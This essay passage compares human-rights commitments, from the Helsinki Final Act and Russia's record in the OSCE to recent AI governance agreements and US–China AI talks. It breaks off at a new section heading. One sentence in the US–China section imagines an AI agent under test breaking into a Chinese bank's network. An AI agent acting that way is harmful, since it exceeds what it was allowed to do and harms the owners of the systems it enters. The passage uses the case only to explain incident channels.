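Oona Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, examined the records of 166 countries over almost forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better records than those that had not. When she allowed for other influences, however, ratification was quite often associated with worse records. She suggested that governments earn approval by ratifying, and that weak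 monitoring lets them keep it without changing their conduct.

Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui's *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) found a similar result for government repression around the world from 1976 to 1999. Ratifying treaties did not reduce repression and was sometimes associated with more of it, but governments repressed less where their citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organizations. They called this the "paradox of empty promises": governments sign for show, but the worldwide acceptance of human rights that makes signing attractive also strengthens the activists who criticize those governments.

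The main difficulty with such comparisons is selection, since governments choose whether to join. Suppose experts score countries from 0 to 100, and those that ratified a treaty average 60 while the rest average 50. The treaty appears to raise scores by 10 points. If the countries that ratified would have averaged 63 anyway, because democracies are quicker to join, the treaty lowered their average by 3. If they would have averaged 45, because governments under criticism join to improve their image, it raised their average by 15. Nobody can observe what a country would have done without the treaty, so researchers have to estimate it.

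Selection can make an agreement look worse or better than it is. James Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, found that dictatorships with several political parties tortured more than other dictatorships and were also more likely to join the Convention against Torture. A simple comparison would therefore make the convention look harmful even if it had no effect. Hungary's record could make the Helsinki promises on travel look more effective than they were. Hungary kept them better than its allies did, but it had begun to open its borders before making those promises.

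Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), tried to deal with the problem using instrumental variables. These are factors that influence whether a country joins a treaty but should not otherwise affect how it treats its citizens, such as its legal tradition or how many of its neighbours have ratified. She combined the statistics with case studies, including Chile and Israel on torture. She found that treaties improved some practices, mainly in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy, where citizens had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success in the courts or in politics. Treaties made little difference in stable dictatorships, where citizens had no such chance. Her method depends on the instruments having no other influence on how governments treat their citizens, which is doubtful for neighbours' ratification, because political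 change often spreads across a region.

Later studies have not agreed on an answer. Yonatan Lupu's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013) estimated how willing governments were to make commitments from their records of joining other treaties, then compared governments that were similarly willing. It found that the UN convention on women's rights improved women's rights, but found no significant effect from the covenant on civil and political rights or the Convention against Torture.

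In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss challenged the data used in most studies, which score countries from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss argued that these monitors have looked harder for abuses over the years and counted more acts as abuse, so a government that behaved the same way would get a worse score in 1999 than in 1979. More countries had also ratified treaties by then, so ratification appeared to be linked to worse behavior. When he corrected for the changing standard, countries that had joined the Convention against Torture had better records than others. His correction removes one source of error but does not solve the selection problem.

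The broadest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), is less encouraging. It collected 224 studies of treaties on all subjects and combined the results of 82. Treaties on trade and finance generally worked, while those on human rights, security and the environment mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators could control that seemed likely to improve the results.

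The Soviet bloc fits Simmons's findings fairly well. Its governments were stable dictatorships in 1975, and these commitments did little to restrain them for about ten years. The promises mattered more once the political system began to loosen. But studies of this kind could easily miss such an effect, because many of them hold a country's level of democracy constant to isolate the treaty's influence. If a promise works by helping people bring about democracy, that adjustment removes the change the researchers want to find.

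The Final Act is even harder to test, because almost every European state signed it and there are hardly any non-signatories for comparison. The exception is Albania, whose rulers stayed out partly because they recognized that their hold on the country depended on isolation, according to archival research described by Pap. They allowed opposition parties in December 1990, only about a year after communist governments in signatory states had fallen. A communist regime could therefore collapse without having signed, though Albania's might have lasted longer if its neighbours had not changed first.

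### The effect of a promise nobody can enforce

Signing the Final Act did not in itself make communist governments less repressive. The evidence is strong, since the Soviet and Czechoslovak authorities imprisoned people who quoted the Act, and Soviet repression was worse in 1983 than in 1975. The statistical studies also give little reason to expect that signing would make a secure dictatorship less repressive.

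It is almost as certain that the promises helped people outside government. They gave small groups in different countries a common set of demands, a deadline for presenting them, and foreign officials who had a right to listen. But people used whichever text suited them best, and in Prague and Gdańsk that was a binding treaty. Without the Final Act, they would have had other documents to cite but no regular conference where they could embarrass their rulers.

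Governments were more likely to keep promises that were specific and that somebody was willing to pay for. A government could grant exit permits or open a border crossing in exchange for a loan without giving up power. Allowing free speech and free elections could mean losing power, and most of the region got them only after its rulers had lost the means or the will to refuse.

The promises could also help a government that had its own reasons to change. By September 1989 thousands of East Germans were waiting in Hungary for a chance to reach the West. A 1969 agreement with East Germany required the Hungarian government to stop them. It suspended the agreement, cited its international human-rights obligations, and let them cross into Austria. The Berlin Wall opened two months later. Human-rights commitments gave Hungary a respectable reason to break a promise to an ally, but they were probably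 not its only reason, since it also needed West German credit and received more of it that autumn.

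## Russia and the Helsinki commitments since 1991

In April 1995, while the Russian army was fighting separatists in Chechnya, President Boris Yeltsin let in observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the CSCE's name since that January. They reported on abuses by both sides and, under the Swiss diplomat Tim Guldimann, helped arrange a ceasefire in 1996. No Soviet government would have allowed foreign observers to do this. Yeltsin's government also had an interest in supporting the OSCE, which it hoped would become Europe's main security body and make NATO less important.

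That hope ended in March 1999, when NATO admitted three former Warsaw Pact members and, twelve days later, began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo without authorization from the UN Security Council. By November Russia was fighting a second war in Chechnya. At an OSCE summit in Istanbul, Yeltsin told the other leaders they had no right to criticize him for it and went home early. Russia still signed the summit documents, promising to withdraw troops and equipment from Moldova and to reduce its forces in Georgia.

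### From Vienna to Munich

A year later, at the ministerial meeting in Vienna in November 2000, most governments wanted a joint declaration that mentioned both Chechnya and the promised troop withdrawals. Russia refused, so the Austrian chair could only issue a statement in her own name. The dispute was as much about the withdrawals as about human rights. Ministers last agreed on a general political declaration in 2002.

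Russia's complaints about the OSCE became more systematic in July 2004, when it issued a joint statement with eight other former Soviet republics. They said the organisation disregarded sovereignty and non-intervention, neglected military and economic security in favour of human rights, and concentrated on the countries "east of Vienna".

Russia's leaders had recent reason to worry about election observers. The OSCE's Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights, in Warsaw, sends observers to elections and publishes their findings. In November 2003 its observers criticized a parliamentary election in Georgia, and the protests that followed brought down President Eduard Shevardnadze, who as Soviet foreign minister had offered to host the human-rights conference in Moscow. A year later, observers faulted a presidential election in Ukraine, and after mass protests and a court ruling,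 the candidate Moscow preferred lost the repeat vote. The observers' reports gave protesters in both countries an outside authority to cite, much as the Final Act had done for Yuri Orlov, though the observers did not cause either upheaval.

In February 2007 Vladimir Putin told a security conference in Munich that people were trying to turn the OSCE into a "vulgar instrument" for the foreign policy of one group of countries. He said its founders had meant it to deal with every aspect of security, and that foreign governments were using supposedly independent organizations to interfere in other states. That autumn the OSCE's election-monitoring office in Warsaw cancelled its mission to the Russian parliamentary election, blaming late visas and limits on the mission's size. In 2024 Russia did not invite the office to observe its presidential election, although all the participating states had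 promised in 1990 to welcome observers.

### Why the veto now favoured Moscow

The consensus rule had worked well for Western governments while Moscow wanted new things that they could withhold. After 1991 the OSCE acquired permanent offices, an annual budget and field missions in more than a dozen countries. A mission usually has a mandate of six or twelve months, which all the participating states must agree to renew. A government that dislikes a mission can therefore end it by refusing to renew its mandate.

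| Year | What Russia would not agree to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Renewing the group in Chechnya | Closed |
| 2004 | Renewing the monitoring of Georgia's border with Russia | Closed |
| 2008 | Renewing the mission to Georgia | Closed in 2009 |
| 2021 | Renewing the observers at two Russian crossings on the Ukrainian border | Closed |
| 2021 | Holding the yearly human-rights meeting in Warsaw | Not held |
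| 2022 | Renewing the monitoring mission in Ukraine | Closed |
| 2023 | Estonia as chair for 2024 | Malta took the post |

If the participating states cannot agree on a budget, the OSCE runs on monthly instalments based on the last one they adopted. They adopted none for 2022, 2023 or 2024, so salaries and programmes were still based on the 2021 budget while prices rose. Russia was not always the only state to object.

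In January 1992 the participating states created an exception to their consensus rule, known as "consensus minus one", for clear and gross violations of human-rights commitments. It lets the other states act without the offending state's consent, and they used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia. Because all the other states must agree, they cannot use it in the same way against a state with even one loyal ally, such as Russia, which is allied with Belarus.

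### Frontiers and inspectors

Moscow sought the Final Act mainly for its promises on frontiers, but later broke them. In August 2008 Russian troops entered Georgia and drove well beyond South Ossetia, the breakaway region where fighting had begun. An EU-commissioned inquiry found that Georgia had started the large-scale fighting by shelling South Ossetia's capital, and that much of the Russian response went far beyond defence. Moscow then recognized South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent states. It annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022.

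Russia continued to endorse the text between these wars. At a summit in Astana in December 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev joined the other leaders in repeating the 1991 declaration that human-rights commitments concern every participating state. In early 2022 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, wrote to Western governments citing the Istanbul and Astana documents, in which the states had promised not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others. He argued that NATO's expansion broke that promise. Western governments replied that the same documents let every state choose its alliances, as Principle I does. The commitments were meant to be read together, but each side quoted only the half that supported its position.

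Russia also undermined the military measures, at first without openly breaking them. The Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm agreement of 1986, requires a state to invite observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for a large exercise in 2017. The rules also exempt surprise drills from advance notice, and Russia was holding one with about 150,000 troops when it seized Crimea. In January 2022 it turned away Latvian inspectors, citing the pandemic. When Ukraine used the document the next month to ask about the troops massing on its border, Russian diplomats did not attend the meeting that followed.

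### An inquiry without consent

Russia has been unable to block the Moscow Mechanism, a procedure agreed at the 1991 conference. Under it, a state that sees a particularly serious threat to human-rights commitments in another state can open an inquiry if nine others support it. A slower version needs only five supporters, but the initiating state must first ask the other government to invite experts. The initiators pick a rapporteur from a standing list, the state under inquiry may pick a second, and those two choose a third. If the state under inquiry refuses to take part, the first rapporteur works alone. The report goes to the Permanent Council, the OSCE's regular decision-making body in Vienna, which can act on it only by consensus.

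On 28 July 2022, 38 states invoked the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism to examine repression inside Russia. Russia named no rapporteur and did not co-operate, so Angelika Nussberger, a former vice-president of the European Court of Human Rights, relied on Russian laws, court decisions and interviews with people outside the government's control. Her report of 22 September described ten years of legislation against "foreign agents", "undesirable" organizations and, since the invasion, critics of the army. She also argued that repression at home and war abroad were connected, a link that Principle VII of the Final Act makes in milder language.

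Fifteen days later the UN Human Rights Council voted 17 to 6, with 24 abstentions, to appoint its own investigator for Russia. Human-rights groups had been asking for one for months, so Nussberger's report was at most part of the reason. The report had no visible effect inside Russia. Governments have kept using the mechanism to produce evidence that other bodies can use. In July 2025, 41 states invoked it over Russia's treatment of Ukrainian prisoners of war.

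### The end of the Moscow Helsinki Group

Four months after Nussberger reported, a Russian court dissolved the Moscow Helsinki Group, the country's oldest human-rights organization. Lyudmila Alexeyeva, who had typed the group's first reports, returned from emigration in the 1990s and led it until her death in 2018. Putin visited her at home on her ninetieth birthday, but by then the group had given up its foreign grants to avoid the humiliating label of "foreign agent" under a 2012 law.

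In December 2022 the Justice Ministry asked the Moscow City Court to close the Moscow Helsinki Group, and the court ordered the closure on 25 January 2023. The main ground was that the group had registered as a Moscow organization but its members had taken part in events and attended trials in other regions. Its lawyers answered that closure was out of all proportion to such a fault. The ministry did not need to discuss human rights to make its case, whereas prosecutors in 1978 had disputed what Orlov's reports said.

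### Double standards

Russia's complaint about double standards is partly justified. NATO used force against a signatory of the Final Act when it bombed Yugoslavia, which is hard to reconcile with Principle II. In 2008 most Western governments recognized Kosovo's independence without Serbia's agreement, which the Final Act requires. Putin cited Kosovo when he annexed Crimea.

Western governments reply that Kosovo was a special case because Serbian forces had expelled much of its population and the UN had administered it for nearly nine years. The International Court of Justice found in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law, but gave no opinion on whether other states were right to recognize Kosovo. The comparison with Crimea also fails because no NATO member annexed Kosovo, whereas Russia annexed Crimea within weeks of sending in troops. Russia had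 also promised in 1994, "in accordance with the principles of the CSCE Final Act", to respect Ukraine's existing borders.

Moscow also says the OSCE protects members of the European Union from the scrutiny it applies to others. Moscow's best example is the closure of the missions in Estonia and Latvia at the end of 2001, when both countries were preparing to join the EU and hundreds of thousands of their Russian-speaking residents still had no citizenship. The field missions are all outside the EU. The Warsaw office assesses elections in Western Europe and the United States, but usually with much smaller teams than it sends elsewhere.

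Defenders of the OSCE point out that it stations its people where governments are weakest or most repressive, and that EU members answer to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. Russia was also subject to that court until 2022. But the 27 EU members can easily find the ten governments needed to start an inquiry under the Moscow Mechanism. Russia has only five formal military allies, including the estranged Armenia, so it would struggle to open one even by the slower route. It is therefore fair to criticise how governments select their targets, though this does not make the findings about Russia less accurate.

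### Lugano, December 2026

Switzerland chaired the OSCE in 2026, and its foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, hosted the annual ministerial meeting in Lugano on 3 and 4 December. Observador's *OSCE está em crise e futuro depende de Rússia e EUA* (2026) reported that only 20 of the 57 participating states sent ministers. The American and Russian ministers did not attend. Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026) reported that the meeting ended without a chair for 2027.

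Lacking a chair is more dangerous than lacking a budget, because there is no fallback. Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary who closed the meeting, warned that without a chair there would be no Permanent Council, no committee meetings and no decisions. The states had until 31 December to agree on one. Consultations were to continue in Vienna the following week, according to Ziegler (2026), in *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*.

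In November Cassis had proposed a package deciding who would chair the OSCE in 2027, 2028 and 2029, which gave the states more to trade than a single post would. The Swiss government said that a large majority supported the plan, but every state had to agree. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway had offered to serve, according to La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l’OSCE* (2026), and *仍未敲定2027年轮值主席国* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, adds Cyprus and Georgia. Euronews' *OSCE set to elect its presidency amid war and mistrust* (2026) described Azerbaijan as a possible compromise.

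Dmitry Polyansky, the Russian ambassador to the OSCE, said in late November that Moscow would not support a candidate "blind", before hearing its plans. According to the Russian state news site Vesti, he added that there were enough objectors without Russia. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because Turkey, for example, does not recognize the government of Cyprus, and many Western governments distrust Georgia's.

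The states did agree on a budget for 2027, which they adopted on 27 November, according to the OSCE (2026). In *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*, Mamrov (2026) reports that Polyansky put it at €123.2 million, 0.1 per cent more than in 2026, and said that Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters had listened to its comments. Spending on the human-rights institutions, about which he said Moscow had questions, stays at its 2026 level, so inflation will reduce what they can do. The total budget is about 11 per cent below 2021's, before adjusting for inflation.

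Polyansky said in Sputnik International's *Russia, US Oppose Increasing OSCE's Budget* (2026) that the United States, like Russia, opposed increasing the OSCE's budget. His account fits an American warning at the previous year's ministerial meeting that the United States might leave unless the OSCE cut its spending and reformed. Fifty years earlier Moscow had faced a fairly united West, but now the organization's two largest powers both want it to be smaller, for different reasons.

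A Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, told the state agency Sputnik that the OSCE was doomed unless the West gave up its confrontational course. Yet Russia has kept its seat in the organization and agreed to fund it for another year. It probably sees some value in a forum where it can speak and veto decisions while giving up little.

### What other governments may have learned

Several governments have openly followed Russia's example in dealing with the OSCE. After observers criticized its presidential election of December 2010, Belarus refused to extend the mission in Minsk, saying the mission had completed its task. Azerbaijan closed the office in Baku in 2015 and two years later used its veto to end the one in Armenia. In the July 2004 statement, nine governments also said that the human-rights part of the package had grown at the expense of the rest.

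Western governments have also adapted. Since 2022, each annual chair has used its own authority to hold a conference in place of the blocked human-rights meeting. Donors fund a support programme in Ukraine, so it does not have to be included in the common budget.

Any lesson governments drew about whether to sign such packages has to be inferred, and the record supports two opposite ones. A cautious authoritarian government might decide never to accept an open-ended review process. Brezhnev agreed to one review meeting, in Belgrade, and sixteen years after he signed, a much weaker government in Moscow stopped objecting that human rights were an internal affair. A more cynical government could conclude that it can sign and then break its commitments with little consequence. Russia reaffirmed all of its commitments in 2010, broke most of them, and kept its vote in the OSCE. It has suffered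 heavy losses from sanctions and war since 2014, but the OSCE imposed none of them.

For a government negotiating a similar package, the more useful lesson may be that linking security to human rights restrained Moscow, to the extent that it ever did, only while Moscow wanted something in return. In 1975 it wanted existing frontiers to be secure. By 2014 Russia wanted to move a frontier, and the other states had little left in the Final Act to offer it.

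## How AI agreements so far treat security and human rights

Governments have reached several agreements on AI since November 2023. Most cover either security or human rights in detail, but not both. Only one clearly requires governments to report on how they have kept their promises, whereas the Final Act guaranteed all its signatories a review meeting.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued a joint declaration at an AI safety summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. The signatories included China, the United States, India and Saudi Arabia. Russia did not take part.

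The Bletchley Declaration mainly concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to address them, but accepted that national approaches could differ. No government promised to test a model, delay its release or report an accident.

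The declaration's signatories listed many matters that had to be addressed, starting with human rights and including fairness, safety and privacy. They named no practice that a government should stop. A government that uses facial recognition to track its critics could sign the declaration and continue tracking them.

The signatories agreed to meet again, but not to examine one another's conduct. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi had their own agendas and statements. The most durable result was a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which the Bletchley governments commissioned and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The report, now called the International AI Safety Report, reviews research but does not assess whether governments have done what they said they would.

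More specific safety commitments attracted fewer governments. On the summit's second day, a smaller group, without China, agreed that governments should help test powerful models before and after release. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in a joint statement to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the statement.

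### The United Nations

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the first, adopted on 21 March, and China drafted the second, adopted on 1 July. Each government co-sponsored the other's text.

The American resolution is more demanding on human rights. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", or that put people's rights at undue risk. Each government decides which of its systems fit that description, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. The Chinese resolution also mentions respect for human rights, but it is mostly about helping developing countries obtain and use AI. It asks for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which fits Beijing's complaints about American restrictions on chip exports.

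Both resolutions leave out military uses. The Assembly addressed these in December 2024 in a third resolution, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirms that international law, including human-rights law, applies to military AI, and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with China in favour and Russia and North Korea against. The resolution is one of the few texts to bring security and human rights together, but it contains no measures comparable to the Final Act's advance notice of military exercises.

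In August 2025 the Assembly created two permanent bodies, again without a vote and for civilian AI only. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that must not prescribe policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its agenda includes human rights, safety and help for poorer countries. The co-chairs summarize the discussion, so governments do not have to negotiate a joint assessment of anyone's record.

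A government could use the Dialogue to criticize another's surveillance, much as Goldberg used the Belgrade meeting, but it would have nothing to withhold if the answer were unsatisfactory. The United States opposed even this light arrangement. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Trump administration had already rejected the idea of international bodies governing AI.

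### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty is called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, and it covers the subjects in its name.

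The convention applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones. Governments must make sure that AI activities are consistent with human rights from a system's design to its retirement. When a system has seriously affected someone's rights, governments must give that person enough information to challenge the decision and an effective way to complain. They must also assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

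The convention's duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can either apply the convention's rules directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. Negotiators agreed to give governments this choice after the United States and several others resisted direct obligations on private firms.

The convention's exemptions for security are wide. It does not cover national defence. A government also need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still comply with international law, including the government's existing human-rights obligations. If an intelligence service uses AI to sort through intercepted messages, for example, it remains bound by any human-rights treaty its government has ratified, but the government does not have to carry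 out the convention's risk assessment or report on the system to the other parties. Governments are most likely to use AI for repression in surveillance and policing, and they have a strong incentive to describe as much of that work as they can as national security.

Under the convention's review procedure, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. The procedure begins only when the convention enters into force, which requires five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. By the middle of 2025, about sixteen parties had signed but none had ratified. The signatories included the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine.

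China and Russia are absent from the convention because they took no part in negotiating it, not because they rejected the final text. The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other states, including Argentina and Japan. China was not among them, and the Council had expelled Russia in March 2022. A state that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the convention is in force, and only if all existing parties agree to invite it.

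### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own AI organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

WAICO's founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil and Serbia (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Indonesia signed too. The signatories are therefore not all authoritarian states, and Serbia also belongs to the Council of Europe. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 34.

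Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that under the agreement, the organization (WAICO) will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, take a "people-centered approach", and work for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes the agreement in nearly the same words. It adds that the Chinese foreign ministry presented the original proposal as a response to the wishes of the Global South and a way to "bridge the AI divide" between rich and poor countries.

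Neither summary mentions human rights, sovereignty or a procedure for reviewing members' conduct. The treaty may still cover them, since a news agency can leave out a lot in six paragraphs. The reference to the UN Charter could support either human rights or sovereignty, because the Charter's purposes include encouraging respect for human rights and its principles include the sovereign equality of states.

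In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that anyone supplying AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. It also opposed using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs or "social systems". This is close to the Soviet position on Basket III in Geneva. It does not establish whether China's partners wrote any of these principles into the WAICO agreement. Brazil and Indonesia have their own reasons to care about sovereignty, including their dependence on foreign technology companies, so they would have needed little persuading.

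Most of the founders probably want practical benefits. A government with few AI engineers and little computing power may hope that membership will bring training, equipment or cheap access to Chinese models.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks achieved little. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign-policy officials who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. That November, however, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

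Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published his article on 13 May 2026, the day before Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing. He proposed a narrow agenda in which officials would compare methods for testing whether a model can help someone cause a catastrophe, including how to organize "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. They would not share specialized biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract dangerous information. Singer thought the talks had a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese institutions now took extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had built its own tests for these risks.

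He rejected a trade of "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and thought a grand bargain on AI was neither realistic nor desirable. He based his case for the talks on a shared interest. Neither government can protect itself alone from misuse of the other country's models, so each gains from better testing on both sides even if it gets nothing else. His agenda does not include human rights.

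Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the dialogue would begin before Xi's visit to the United States. Asia Times expected the main topics to be the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

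During Xi's state visit later that month, the governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match in substance but give the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after the US president's preferred name for the technology, and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue".

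The dialogue is the seventh item in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The other items include tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade, Iran's nuclear programme, drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. None of the items concerns human rights. The two governments were willing to announce agreements on very different subjects together, but the Chinese list does not make any item depend on another.

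On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

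An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, like the notice of military exercises in Basket I. If an AI agent that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese bank's network, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident, not an attack. The Final Act set a threshold and a deadline for giving notice, but public statements about the new channel gave neither. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a threshold, a government that did not report an incident could say it had not thought it serious enough.

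Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope is uncertain because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, a much smaller group that would leave a lot of room for autonomous drones.

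The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions no agreement on military decisions and no separate session of the dialogue. Beijing may have accepted what Bessent described and chosen not to publicize it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a commitment. Kissinger and Gromyko similarly disagreed in 1974 about what the Soviet Union had promised on emigration.

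The US and China continued to compete during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

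### Comparing the agreements

| Agreement | Participants | Security or safety | Human rights | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China | Joint study of frontier risks | General mention | Further summits, but no check on conduct |
| UN resolutions on civilian AI, 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Safe and trustworthy civilian systems | Call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human-rights law | Yearly dialogue and scientific report, created in 2025 |
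| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | 159 votes to 2, with Russia against | Exchange of views | Statement that human-rights law applies | Report on governments' views |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | About 16 signatories and no ratifications by mid-2025 | Defence excluded, national security exempt | Binding duties, with remedies and risk assessments | Reports to a conference, once in force |
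| WAICO agreement, 2026 | At least 34 states, including China and Russia | "Beneficial, safe and fair" AI | Not mentioned in Chinese media summaries | Not mentioned in Chinese media summaries |
| US–China understandings, 2026 | Two states | Testing, incident channel, human role in military decisions | None announced | Further meetings |

The six cases in the table suggest that agreements gain many signatures when their human-rights language is general and few when they impose specific duties, and that rivals leave human rights out of security talks. Six is a small sample, and the same few governments shaped most of the cases, so each part of this pattern needs checking against other agreements.

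General language on human rights seems acceptable to almost everyone, but it has not guaranteed wide membership. China endorsed such language at Bletchley and twice at the UN. It also signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, whose signatories hope for AI that is "human rights based". The United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States objected to what it saw as excessive regulation, and Britain wanted more on national security and clearer arrangements for global governance.

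The small membership of the Council of Europe's convention does not by itself show that states avoid specific duties on human rights. The convention is also legally binding, regional in origin and closed to uninvited states, and any of these could explain the number. WAICO offers a partial comparison because its founding agreement is also a treaty. That agreement gained about twice as many signatories in two weeks as the convention had in nine months. But WAICO also offers poorer countries the prospect of help with AI, so its lead does not show that they were avoiding duties on human rights.

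A better test is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which makes specific promises and has no legal force. The member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted it in November 2021. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China accepted this, although its police run one of the world's largest camera networks. The United States was not then a member. Members are supposed to write their own reports every four years on what they have done, but there is no penalty for a bad one.

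Specific wording about human rights is therefore not enough to keep authoritarian governments out of an agreement. They seem to object more when a promise is binding or others can check it, whether or not it concerns human rights. China stayed out of the testing arrangement at Bletchley and the Seoul statement on thresholds, both about safety. In September 2024 it also declined to endorse a "blueprint for action" on military AI that about 60 states supported at another summit in Seoul. The American vote against the UN panel shows that democracies can dislike outside scrutiny too.

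The last part of the pattern, that security talks between rivals leave out human rights, is based on evidence from only one pair of countries. The American and Chinese lists from 2026 fit it, but they do not show which side kept the subject out. China would certainly have resisted including it, but nothing suggests that the Trump administration asked. The Biden administration went a little further. After the Geneva talks of 2024, the White House said that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by" China, but the two governments reached no agreement on the issue.

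## Whether a Helsinki-type package could bring authoritarian states into an AI regime

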